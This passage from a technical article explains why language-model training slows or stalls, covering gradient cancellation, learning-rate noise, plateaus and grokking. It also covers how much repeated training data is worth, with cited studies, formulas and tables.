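In this formula, progress slows either because the model's predictions change less or because the changes cancel out more. During the early slowdown in their language models, M fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which reduced progress by a factor of 1.5. D rose from 0.5 to 0.95 over the same period, so 1 − D fell from 0.5 to 0.05, a tenfold reduction. Cancellation therefore accounted for most of the slowdown.

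The cancellation seems to occur because the gradients of individual tokens increasingly pulled the same parameters in opposite directions. To check this, Mircea and colleagues used the gradients to estimate how each token's loss should change after a step. After the slowdown, the estimates closely matched the actual changes. They also found that the loss surface was becoming flatter, which counts against another explanation they considered, that the surface had become so steep that updates overshot the best values for some tokens.

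Conflict between tokens' gradients would help explain why larger models slow down less, since more parameters give a model more ways to improve one prediction without worsening another. The average opposition between gradients was slightly higher in the larger models, but these models also had more parameters on which the tokens' gradients mostly pointed the same way.

Some cancellation is unavoidable, even in a perfect model. Suppose "all" follows "So long and thanks for" 44 times out of 100, and the model gives it exactly that probability. The gradient pushes the logit for "all" up by 0.56 each time "all" appears and down by 0.44 each time another word does. Over the 100 occurrences, the upward and downward pushes each total 24.6, so they cancel. The model has nothing left to learn here, so a high value of D doesn't by itself show that a model is failing to learn something it could. But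 unpredictable text can't fully explain the early slowdown, because larger models go on to reach a much lower loss.

The size of the effect also depends on the gap between measurements. Mircea and colleagues compared each checkpoint with one at twice as many steps, and found more cancellation over shorter gaps. After a single step, the changes on text outside the training batch cancelled almost completely well before the slowdown began. Some of this cancellation may be random movement that averages out over longer periods. The tenfold figure comes from comparing successive doublings of training, so comparing equal numbers of steps might give a different split.

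The measurements also don't show what would happen if training could avoid the conflict. Mircea and colleagues suggest that reducing the conflict directly might improve a model without making it larger. If an experiment did this and the slowdown disappeared, that would be much stronger evidence that the conflict causes the slowdown.

### Gradient noise sets a floor

The gradient from one batch of text differs a little from the gradient over all the data, and this random error keeps the parameters moving even when they are close to their best values.

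Suppose the loss in one direction is ½λx², where x is the distance from the minimum, and the random error in the gradient has variance σ². Each step adds r²σ² to the variance of x. The true gradient pulls x back towards zero, which removes a fraction of about 2rλ of the variance at each step. The two effects balance when the variance is rσ²/(2λ), and the average loss is then

½λ × rσ²/(2λ) = rσ²/4

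The curvature cancels out because the parameter stays closer to the minimum in a steeper direction, but the loss rises faster with distance. The contributions from many directions add up, so the total can be substantial. Halving the learning rate halves this part of the loss, but more training at the same rate does not reduce it.

A low learning rate from the start would avoid the noise but make the slow directions even slower. This is why people use a high rate for most of the run and reduce it at the end. In Wen's river valley, the loss from noise is the height above the river. Wen proves that this height is proportional to the learning rate under simplifying assumptions, including a perfectly straight river.

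To test the valley picture, Wen trained a language model with 124 million parameters at a constant learning rate and saved it after 20 billion and 25 billion tokens. Wen then measured the loss at points on a straight line between the two sets of parameters. The loss dipped in the middle, as it should if the two saved models were on opposite sides of a valley. In a second run, Wen lowered the learning rate over those 5 billion tokens, and the loss fell steadily along the line. This fits a model moving down one side of the valley towards the river. Two lines can't establish the shape of the whole surface in 124 million dimensions, but they show that much of the loss at a high learning rate is easy to remove.

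Luo and colleagues measured how much cutting the learning rate lowers the loss. They trained a model for 8,000 steps at a rate of 0.0003, then cut the rate to 0.00009. They compared it with a model that stayed at the higher rate, matching the two by the sum of their learning rates over all steps rather than by the number of steps, so 3,000 steps at the lower rate count the same as 900 at the higher one. The loss of the model with the reduced rate gradually fell to about 0.09 below the other's, and then the gap stopped growing. For comparison, doubling the length of OLMo-7B's whole run would lower its loss by only about 0.07.

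From experiments like this, Luo and colleagues built a formula for the whole learning curve:

L(t) = a + b S(t)^(−c) − R(t)

S(t) is the sum of all the learning rates up to step t. The first two terms are the familiar floor and power law, with S(t) in place of the number of steps. R(t) is the extra drop from reducing the learning rate:

R(t) = B × Σ (r_(k−1) − r_k) × [1 − (C r_k^(−γ) S_k(t) + 1)^(−β)]

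Here r_k is the learning rate at step k, and S_k(t) is the sum of the learning rates from step k to step t. B, C, β and γ are constants fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the scale of the logits. Each cut in the learning rate eventually lowers the loss by B times the size of the cut. The expression in square brackets rises from near 0 towards 1 because the benefit takes time to arrive. A power law fitted this delay better than an exponential, as one would expect if the steep directions settle quickly and the flat ones take much longer.

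They fitted the formula to three training runs at each of three model sizes, then used it to predict the loss of runs with other schedules, some of them three times as long. For the largest model, with 400 million parameters, the predictions were off by 0.005 on average. They also searched for the schedule with the lowest predicted final loss. That schedule kept the learning rate constant for most of the run and then lowered it, and it beat the usual cosine schedule in actual training. The formula covers training on fresh text, so it may not apply to repeated data.

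Under the formula, gains also shrink late in a run because the learning rate is lower. If progress depends on the sum of the learning rates, a step at a tenth of the peak rate contributes only a tenth as much as a step at the peak. In a cosine schedule that ends at a tenth of its peak, the first 10% of steps after warm-up contribute about 18% of the total, and the last 10% contribute about 2%. The loss can still fall noticeably at the end, but much of that drop is a one-time gain from removing noise.

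### Which explanations compete?

The main disagreement is about where the power law comes from. In the rare-pattern explanation, the exponent depends on how common different patterns are in the data. *Universal One-third Time Scaling* attributes the exponent to the softmax and the loss function, and says it should be about 1/3 for any data in which the right answer is usually clear.

Measured exponents haven't settled the question. The rare-pattern explanation also gives exactly 1/3 when s is 0.5, and the value of s that Michaud and colleagues chose for their artificial task gives 0.29, close to that. Hoffmann's group found 0.28 for the amount of data, and Hestness and colleagues found 0.30 and 0.36 in early work on language models. *Universal One-third Time Scaling* argues that Hoffmann's figure is slightly low because the learning-rate schedule changed with the length of the run.

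The softmax explanation predicts a specific number in advance, whereas s can be adjusted to match almost any result. The exponent in the toy model also stayed at 1/3 when the researchers gave its data a power-law structure. But this explanation is less able to account for the late part of Pythia's training, after the logits stop spreading out. A clearer test would be to train the same language model on texts with different mixes of common and rare patterns. If the exponent changed with the mix, the data would have to be at least partly responsible.

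Both mechanisms could also operate in the same model. The loss above the floor would then be a sum of two power laws, and the one with the smaller exponent would dominate late in training. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* similarly argues that each softmax inside a network can add its own term with an exponent of 1/3. Adding more of these terms makes the remaining loss larger without changing the exponent.

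Zero-sum learning is compatible with either explanation, because it describes how changes on individual tokens combine and doesn't predict an exponent. But it is evidence against the idea that solved examples alone cause the early slowdown. If they did, the changes on individual tokens should have become much smaller, but they shrank by only a third while cancellation increased sharply. This evidence is not decisive, because each doubling of training contains more steps than the one before, so the change per step could have shrunk considerably more.

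Noise causes some of the cancellation, because a random movement of the parameters improves some predictions and worsens others. This raises D even when the tokens have no lasting conflict. But noise probably explains only a small part of the early slowdown. A cosine schedule removes much of the noise by the end of a run, yet in Mircea and colleagues' cosine runs, the slopes were still far shallower after the bend than before it.

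The explanation based on noise is compatible with those based on solved examples and slow directions. Wen illustrates this with an invented language in which each city has its own distribution of residents' names. The curvature of the loss at its minimum is about 0.02 for a city where 99% of residents have the same name, and 0.5 for a city split evenly between two names. Learning the near-certain name means moving a long way in a flat direction, which favours a high learning rate. The evenly split city has a steep minimum, where a high rate keeps pushing the probabilities away from 50%. In Wen's experiments, the model learned the predictable names mainly while the rate was high and the uncertain ones mainly as it fell.

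Each explanation suggests a different way to make progress again. If noise is keeping the loss high, lowering the learning rate should reduce it fairly quickly. If the model lacks rare patterns, it needs text that contains more of them. Olmo 3's large improvement in mathematics during midtraining fits this explanation, although its learning rate was falling at the same time. If tokens conflict because they share too few parameters, a larger model should help more than a longer run.

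## Why does learning sometimes stall and then resume?

Progress that follows a power law slows steadily and never speeds up again, whereas progress on a plateau nearly stops and later speeds up. The two are hard to tell apart during the plateau because both show only a tiny gain per step.

### Saddle points

Training slows wherever the gradient is small. This happens near the lowest point of the loss, but also near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero and the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, like the ground at the top of a mountain pass.

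Suppose the loss near a saddle is x² − y². Training quickly shrinks x, while y grows at the rate 2y, which multiplies it by ten every 1.15 units of time. Growing from 0.001 to 0.01 therefore takes y as long as growing from 0.1 to 1, but the first lowers the loss by about 0.0001 and the second by 0.99. So y moves away from the saddle the whole time, but most of the fall in loss comes at the end.

Neural networks have many saddles because their hidden units are interchangeable. A hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple function and passes on the result. Swapping two units, along with all their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged. If two units have exactly the same weights, they get the same gradient, so they stay identical and the network behaves as if it had one fewer unit. Random initial weights make the units slightly different, but near a saddle those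 differences take a long time to grow.

David Saad and Sara Solla analysed this kind of stall in 1995, in a network that learns to copy another network. The learner's hidden units first became nearly alike, each partly imitating all the units of the other network, and the error stayed flat until the learner's units specialised. Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari showed in 2000 that a point with zero gradient in a small network reappears in a larger one as a line of such points, along which two units together do what one did in the small network. Some of these points can be saddles and others local minima, where no nearby point has lower error but a more distant one might.

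In *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, Maleknia and Sato (2026) added noise to the data in a model of this type. They prove that, with enough data or little enough variance, training almost always ends with the network fitting the noise. They only conjecture that training passes a series of saddles on the way. In language models, attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from earlier tokens, may specialise in a similar way, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers have not fully established the link to saddles in realistic transformers.

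### A plateau that can be worked out exactly

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) simplifies the problem by removing the nonlinear functions, so the network only multiplies its input by two layers of weights in turn. The data then split into separate patterns, or modes, each linking a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs. The strength s of a mode measures how strongly the two combinations vary together in the data.

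For one mode, let a be the weight in the first layer and b the weight in the second. The network has learned the mode when ab = s, and the loss is ½(s − ab)². Gradient descent with small steps gives

da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab)

Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so when both are tiny, neither can change quickly. If a and b start equal, their product u = ab follows

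du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Growth is slow when u is near 0, fastest at u = s/2 and slow again near s. Solving the equation gives the time at which u reaches half of s:

t = (1/2s) ln((s − u₀)/u₀)

With a starting value u₀ of 0.001, a mode with s = 1 reaches half strength at t = 3.5. A mode with s = 0.1 takes until t = 23. A network that has to learn both goes through the following stages:

| Time | Strong mode learned | Weak mode learned | Total loss |
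|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.504 |
| 2 | 5% | 1.5% | 0.454 |
| 3.5 | 50% | 2% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 96% | 2.7% | 0.0057 |
| 10 | 100% | 7% | 0.0043 |
| 20 | 100% | 36% | 0.0021 |
| 23 | 100% | 50% | 0.0012 |
| 30 | 100% | 80% | 0.0002 |

The loss has one plateau at the start and another after the network learns the strong mode. It falls about four times as fast at t = 20 as at t = 7, which a power law cannot produce. However, the weak mode accounts for only 1% of the initial loss, so on an ordinary graph the later plateau would look like the end of training, even though the network has barely begun to learn the weak mode.

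The plateaus come from having two layers. With a single layer, each mode would follow du/dt = s − u, so it would learn fastest at the start, and both modes would be about half learned by t = 0.7. Smaller starting weights also lengthen the plateaus. If u₀ were a millionth instead of a thousandth, the strong mode would reach half strength at t = 6.9 and the weak one at t = 58.

Every point with zero gradient in this network is either a saddle or a best possible solution, so a stalled run will almost always resume. Saxe and colleagues also simulated a nonlinear network on the same task, and its modes followed similar curves, though they warn that this similarity probably depends on the task. Other researchers have seen several plateaus in a row in deep networks of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) describes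 how training with small initial weights stays near one saddle until it escapes, then may approach another at a lower loss. Proofs cover only certain cases, and according to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), describing the full course of training in deeper networks remains an open problem.

### Early alignment can help or trap a network

Sometimes the loss stays flat and learning never resumes. *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2025) studies networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and very small initial weights. At first the network's output is close to zero, so all the units respond to nearly the same errors. Their weights change direction much faster than they grow, and most units settle into a few shared directions before the loss has changed much.

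This alignment can be useful because a network whose units share a few directions is simpler than its size suggests, and researchers often link such simplicity to better predictions on new data. Large initial weights make it easier to fit the training data, but the network may then fit it without learning useful features.

An example with three data points shows the drawback. The inputs are roughly −1, 0 and 1, and the targets are 1, 0.1 and 1. Two hidden units are enough to fit this V shape, but Boursier and Flammarion prove that with small initial weights, training ends at the best straight line, which here is flat at about 0.7. More units or more training time would not help. In their simulation of a similar example, the units had aligned by about step 3,000, and the network still produced a straight line after 2 million steps.

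The network gets stuck because all the active units with positive output weights point in nearly the same direction and act as a single unit. Fitting the V would require a unit that points in a different direction, but no such unit is left to grow. Units with negative output weights can't help, because adding one to the straight line only raises the loss.

The proof depends on the kind of unit and on the balance between the initial weights of the two layers. With a different balance, the same network can fit the same three points. Still, Boursier and Flammarion saw a similar failure on a larger example, where the network became equivalent to one with five units although fitting the data required eight. They suspect that such networks may still predict new data well, despite failing to minimise the training loss.

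### A plateau in learning facts

Language models can stall while they learn facts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a 44-million-parameter model on biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and current city. The researchers had 25 sentence templates for each attribute. For each person, they used 20 in training and kept the other 5 for testing, so the model could not succeed just by memorising sentences.

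They then measured the loss on the attributes alone. A model that knows the list of 200 universities, but not who went where, cannot get its loss on that attribute below ln 200, or 5.3. The model quickly reached this kind of baseline and stayed there, sometimes for a long time, before it began to connect people with their attributes. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

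The network was changing during the plateau even though its loss stayed flat. To recall a fact about a person, the network has to use attention to carry information from the person's name to the position where it predicts the attribute. Until it learns to do this, the gradient from a wrong answer spreads over irrelevant words, and little of it reaches the parts of the network that could store the fact.

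To test this explanation, Zucchet and colleagues saved copies of a model at different points in training. They then trained a new model from scratch but replaced its attention patterns with those of a saved copy. Patterns from later in the plateau made the new model learn faster, and with patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model, probably because attention then focused on the type of attribute rather than the name.

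Training the model on some people more often than others shortened the plateau. The i-th most common person appeared with a frequency proportional to i^(−α), so everyone appears equally often when α = 0. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8. At α = 0.7, the most common person appears about 126 times as often as the thousandth. This is probably because the attention pattern is the same for everyone, so the model can learn it from a few of the most common people and then use it for the rest.

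When some people appeared in the data more often than others, the model learned facts about the rarer ones more slowly after the plateau. Training on a small group first and then on everyone equally avoided much of this slowdown, and the model had learned more by the end. Changing the model's size, the learning rate or the batch size did not remove the basic pattern. These results come from small models and one artificial task, and most of the experiments used a single random seed. Ordinary text mixes many tasks, so a plateau on one of them might not show in the average loss.

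### Grokking

The best-known delay in neural network training is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it succeeds on new ones. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) introduced the term in *Grokking*, after training small transformers on tables of arithmetic. In one experiment, a network was trained on half of all the divisions modulo 97 (arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96) and tested on the other half. It got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the test half barely improved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect.

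The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. On another task, when the network trained on 25–30% of the table, removing 1% of the data increased the median time to success by 40–50%. With more data, training and test accuracy rose more closely together. With weight decay, the network needed less than half as much data as it did with most other changes to training.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, linked the delay to the size of the weights. They produced grokking on images and text, and eliminated it on arithmetic. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, gave this idea a more rigorous basis. They showed that with weak weight decay, training first finds a solution that fits the data, almost as if there were no weight decay. It then drifts slowly among such solutions towards smaller weights. The drift takes time proportional to 1/λ,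 where λ is the strength of the weight decay.

An example with three weights, adapted from *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025), shows both stages. A linear model has to learn to add three numbers, but its only training example is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Suppose its weights start at (3, 0, −3) and λ is 0.001. Within about 2 units of time, training raises all three weights equally, to about (4, 1, −2). These add up to 3, so the model gets the training example right, but it gives 6 instead of 3 for 2 + 0 + 1.

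The training example now provides almost no gradient, and weight decay slowly evens out the weights. The model's answer to 2 + 0 + 1 falls to about 4.1 at time 1,000 and 3.15 at time 3,000, and the weights approach (1, 1, 1), the correct rule. If the model rounds its answer to the nearest whole number, the rounded answer suddenly becomes correct at about time 1,800, although the weights have been improving smoothly. Graphs of grokking also tend to use a logarithmic time axis, which makes a long improvement late in training look abrupt.

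Smaller weights do not guarantee better answers, and Boursier and colleagues say their theorem alone does not imply improvement on new data. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) prove that linear models trained with weight decay fit their training data early, continue to do badly on new data and eventually do well. Weaker weight decay can make the delay arbitrarily long, and suitable settings can remove it. In their experiments, small nonlinear networks responded to the settings in much the same way.

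Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues' division experiment didn't use any. Boursier and colleagues suggest that in classification, gradient descent can cause the later improvement by itself, much as it keeps changing the direction of a linear classifier's weights after the training loss is close to zero. They believed that grokking in regression, where the model predicts a number, required weight decay, but Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of grokking in linear regression without weight decay.

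Another explanation is that the network first fits the data with small changes to its weights and only later learns useful features. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) concludes that nobody has yet proposed a unified explanation. Different causes may produce the same learning curve. In the simple model in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), the network can nearly learn the right feature while leftover effects of irrelevant features keep its test accuracy low.

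### Apparent plateaus

Sometimes only the measurement is flat. Zucchet and colleagues' accuracy score counted an attribute as correct only if the model got every token right. Suppose an answer has five tokens, and the model gets each one right independently with the same probability:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 3% |
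| 0.8 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 77% |

The model improves a lot between the first two rows, but its score hardly moves. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that such measures can create apparent jumps, and recommends checking whether anything inside the network changed at the same time. The plateau in factual learning was not such an artefact, because the loss was also flat.

A high learning rate can also hide progress. The small Daedalus model, for example, seemed to have stalled while its learning rate stayed at the peak. Engineers can check for this by briefly training a copy of the model while lowering the learning rate. If the copy's loss drops quickly, noise from the high rate was hiding at least part of the progress.

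### What a flat curve can tell an observer

A flat curve shows that the measured quantity is barely changing under the current data and settings. It does not show whether the network has learned everything it can, is near a saddle, or is in a trap like the one in the three-point example. The network may still be changing, as Zucchet and colleagues' model was developing the attention it needed while its loss stayed flat.

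Other measurements can narrow down the possibilities. A smoother score may show progress that doesn't appear in accuracy, and measuring the loss on each task separately may show a weak pattern that is lost in the average. Comparing the loss with a known baseline also helps. If the loss on universities is stuck at ln 200, the model still has something to learn, though more training with the current method may not help. If the loss is already at the level set by the unpredictability of the data, more training can't lower it on new examples.

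Examples of grokking are weak grounds for continuing a stalled run. Researchers can tell that a plateau was temporary only if they train long enough to see it end, and runs that stay flat are probably less likely to become papers. The known cases therefore show that late improvement is possible, but not how often it happens. Even when a stalled run would eventually improve, changing the data, weight decay or initial weights may take much less compute than waiting.

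## What is another pass over the same data worth?

Once a training run has used all the suitable text, it can continue only by repeating that text. A second pass still lowers the loss, because a model doesn't learn everything in the text from one pass. But the model has already learned part of each example, and a larger share of what remains is detail that won't help with new text.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to measure how quickly repeats lose their value. They assumed that a token loses a fixed fraction of its value each time it is repeated. Under that assumption, R epochs over U unique tokens are worth as much as a single pass over D′ fresh tokens:

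D′ = U + kU × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/k))

The constant k sets how slowly the value decays, and their fit put it at about 15.

| Epochs | Equivalent epochs of fresh text | Average value of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.91 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 0.63 |
| 40 | 14.9 | 0.36 |
| No limit | 16 | 0 |

"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" tested how much is lost by repeating data. In its largest comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained for one pass over 178 billion tokens. Four passes became a common rule of thumb for how many times to repeat data.

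The rule has exceptions. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) notes that the developers of Phi-4 reported gains for up to 12 epochs on synthetic data, and that theoretical work suggests larger datasets can be repeated more often. Under the formula, repeats can become worthless but never harmful, but Muennighoff and colleagues saw the loss rise partway through some runs, including runs of 44 epochs, and their formula underestimated the final loss of those runs.

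### Value and cost

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compares each run that repeats data with two others. One makes a single pass over the same unique text, which shows whether it is worth training further once the text runs out. The other trains for just as long on entirely fresh text, which shows what is lost by not having more data.

The first comparison gives the value of a repeated token:

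η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

D is the total number of training tokens, including repeats, and U_eq is the amount of fresh text that would give the same loss in one pass. η is 1 if repeats are as good as fresh text and 0 if they are worthless. For example, a 59-million-parameter model that made two passes over 25 billion tokens reached the loss expected from 46.2 billion fresh tokens. The second pass was therefore worth 21.2 billion fresh tokens, which gives η = 0.85. This estimate is rough because the learning curve is so flat at that point that a change of 0.002 in the measured loss could move η anywhere between 0.63 and 1.12.

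The second comparison gives the extra loss relative to training on fresh text. Chai and Xiong measured both quantities on a grid of 175 runs, with models of 23 million to 361 million parameters, 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter, and 1 to 16 epochs.

At every training length, a second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as the same amount of fresh text. The value of further epochs fell at very different rates depending on training length. At 5 tokens per parameter, the average value of a repeated token fell from about 0.9 after two epochs to zero or below after eight. At 300 tokens per parameter, it was still about 0.65 after eight.

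The cost depends mainly on one number, z, the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter:

extra loss = 0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = (R − 1)N/U

N is the number of parameters. The loss here is in bits per byte of text, and the models typically scored a little over 1. The following table applies the formula to two training lengths:

| Epochs | z at 20 tokens per parameter | Extra loss | z at 300 tokens per parameter | Extra loss |
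|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.012 | 0.04 | 0.0006 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 0.061 | 0.19 | 0.003 |
| 16 | 12 | 0.29 | 0.8 | 0.016 |

Total training is fixed within each half of the table, so more epochs also mean less unique text, which is why z rises so steeply. Going from 4 to 16 epochs multiplies the extra passes by five and divides the unique text by four, so z grows twentyfold.

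Chai and Xiong define the critical epoch count, R_c, as the number of epochs at which repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones on average:

R_c ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

The formula gives about 5.5 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and 10.6 at 300. The measured values were 4.0 to 5.3 at up to 20 tokens per parameter, where the formula is slightly high, and 10.0 to 11.8 at 300. Model size made almost no difference.

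The critical count rises with longer training because the harm from repeating shrinks faster than the benefit of fresh text. At a fixed number of epochs, going from 20 to 300 tokens per parameter gives the model 15 times as much unique text. According to the formula, this cuts the harm from repeating by a factor of about 18, but cuts the benefit of replacing the repeats with fresh text by a factor of only about 1.7.

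The critical count describes the average value of all the repeats, and a model may keep improving well beyond it, so reaching it doesn't mean that training should stop. On a billion unique tokens, a 127-million-parameter model reached its lowest loss after about 15 epochs, although the critical count at that training length is between 8 and 9.

### Why larger models need fewer epochs on the same text

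If the amount of unique text is fixed, doubling the size of the model doubles z. A larger model has more parameters for each unique token, so it can fit more of the accidental details of the text. Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens and compared each one with its own result after a single epoch:

| Model | Best number of epochs | Change in loss after 4 epochs | After 16 | After 32 |
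|---|---|---|---|---|
| 127M | 15.3 | −0.074 | −0.091 | −0.087 |
| 252M | 7.9 | −0.077 | −0.076 | −0.056 |
| 511M | 5.8 | −0.101 | −0.070 | −0.009 |
| 1B | 4.1 | −0.091 | +0.019 | +0.191 |
| 2B | 3.6 | −0.090 | +0.120 | +0.496 |

All five models benefited from four epochs. After 16 epochs, the two largest were worse than if they had stopped after one. In a related experiment, larger models' loss on their training text kept falling after 32 epochs even though their loss on new text was far higher than with fresh training data, the usual sign of overfitting.

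The pattern changes if the larger model also gets more text. When Chai and Xiong gave every model 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number of epochs on web text stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 for models from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

This explains most of the apparent conflict between earlier studies. Fuzhao Xue and colleagues reported in 2023 that repetition harms larger models more, but they held the amount of unique text fixed. Muennighoff and colleagues found four epochs almost harmless near 20 tokens per parameter, where z is about 0.6 and the predicted penalty is about 0.01. Experiments that repeat a small subset many times have a very high z for that subset, so they should show a large penalty.

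*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also finds that the penalty for repeating data grows faster than the number of repeats and is steeper for larger models and smaller datasets. In its formula, a repeated token still counts as useful training but also adds to a separate overfitting penalty, so repetition can do net harm, which the 2023 formula rules out. Of the 80 runs with repeated data that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass over the same text, 21 ended with a higher loss.

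Tian Qin and colleagues concluded in 2026 that repeats become less valuable as the number of tokens per parameter rises, but Chai and Xiong found the opposite, and the disagreement is unresolved. Qin's group inferred the value from a fitted formula, which can turn tiny errors in the loss into large errors in the value. Qin's group also tuned weight decay for each run, while Chai and Xiong used none. Weight decay makes repetition less harmful, so the exact critical counts may not apply to models trained with it. They also may not apply to models much larger than 2 billion parameters.

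### The arrangement of repeats

The same number of repeats can have very different effects depending on how they are spaced. Chai and Xiong compared ordinary epochs with runs that repeated each portion of the text several times in a row before moving on. The back-to-back repeats raised the loss by up to 0.46, while shuffling the order of the portions within each epoch changed it by less than 0.01.

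Repeating text in a row also almost closed the gap between the loss on training text and the loss on new text. For a 511-million-parameter model after eight epochs, the gap fell from 0.10 to 0.005. The model with the smaller gap was worse, even though developers often take a small gap as a sign that a model is not overfitting.

The value of another pass also depends on the kind of text. After 16 epochs on computer code, the most predictable of seven sources, a 59-million-parameter model's loss was 0.16 above its lowest point. The same model's loss on books had not started to rise by then. Splitting repeated text into tokens differently on each pass lowered the loss by 0.154 at 16 epochs but raised it slightly at four or fewer.

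### Repeating a small part of the data

Large datasets often contain many copies of a few documents, even after developers try to remove duplicates. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) tested the effect by training models on 100 billion tokens, of which 90% appeared once and 10% came from a small repeated subset. With 0.1% of the data repeated 100 times, an 800-million-parameter model performed almost as poorly as one with 340 million parameters.

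In experiments by Hernandez and colleagues, repeating a subset of the training data did the most harm at an intermediate number of repeats. If a tenth of training goes to a large subset repeated twice, the repeats are nearly as useful as fresh text. If it goes to a tiny subset repeated many thousands of times, the model can memorise the subset using little of its capacity, and those examples then add almost nothing to the gradient. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the worst case is a subset small enough to memorise but large enough to use up much of the model's capacity. The harm was greatest at about the point where the loss on the repeated text approached zero.

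The damage was worst for a general skill, copying a passage from earlier in the same text. When 3% of the training data was repeated at the most harmful rate, models copied as poorly as models with a third as many parameters, although their overall loss was no worse than that of models 15% smaller. The repetition also weakened induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. This suggests the models had come to rely more on memorised text and less on a rule that works for any text.

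Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, reran the experiment with training lengths closer to the Chinchilla reference point, again taking 10% of the training tokens from a repeated subset. A 34-million-parameter model was harmed most by a subset of about 50,000 tokens repeated about 1,400 times, while a 344-million-parameter model was harmed most by a subset of about 4.5 million tokens repeated about 155 times.

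The losses peaked at only 1.0% to 4.2% above those of models trained without repeats, but late in training even a small reduction in loss takes a lot of compute. At its worst point, the 344-million-parameter model did no better than a model trained on fresh text with 67% of the compute, so repeating a tenth of the data wasted about a third of the compute. That estimate comes from a curve fitted to only six runs.

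The implications for the largest models are unclear. For a model with around 60 billion parameters, the fitted trend puts the worst number of repeats at one, which in this count means no repetition at all. Chudnovsky and colleagues therefore don't treat the trend as an exact prediction at that scale. They also found a similar peak in a linear regression model with access to only some of the relevant inputs, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on anything specific to language models.

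Chai and Xiong tested milder repetition, with up to 32 copies. When half of the training tokens came from a subset repeated twice, the loss rose by at most about 0.004. With eight repeats, it rose by 0.02 to 0.03. No mixture in their main test of partial repetition did better than fresh text.

### Memorisation and the number of copies

Repeating a passage can add little to a model's general ability while making the model much more likely to reproduce that passage word for word. According to the literature review in *FictionalQA* (2025), the most widely confirmed finding about memorisation is that repetition increases it. Larger models also memorise more, and with fewer repetitions.

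*Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) finds that memorisation rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies of a passage, so going from 10 copies to 100 adds about as much as going from 1 to 10. Memorisation eventually levels off. Structurally simpler passages are easier to memorise when there are few copies, but complexity makes almost no difference when there are very many.

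Models can also reproduce text they have seen only once. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examines text that a model called Comma produced without a prompt, and looks for passages of at least 50 tokens that exactly match its training data. The first 50 tokens of these passages appeared a median of 25 times in the data. They appeared at least 100 times for 40% of the passages and only once for 18%.

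None of this shows how hard it would be to remove the memorised text afterwards.

### Fine-tuning on long reasoning

Many repetitions can be very useful in fine-tuning. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained pretrained models on long worked solutions, each of which could contain thousands of tokens. Every run had 51,200 training steps with one example per step, so a run could use 51,200 examples once, 6,400 examples eight times, or 400 examples 128 times. The table gives average accuracy on two sets of competition mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions:

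| Epochs | Different examples | Olmo 3 7B accuracy | Training tokens predicted correctly | Qwen3 4B accuracy | Training tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 75.7% | 8.4% | 76.6% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 84.1% | 21.8% | 88.5% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 92.2% | 29.1% | 96.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 98.0% | 25.7% | 99.9% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 100% | 22.9% | 100% |
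| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 100% | 12.4% | 100% |

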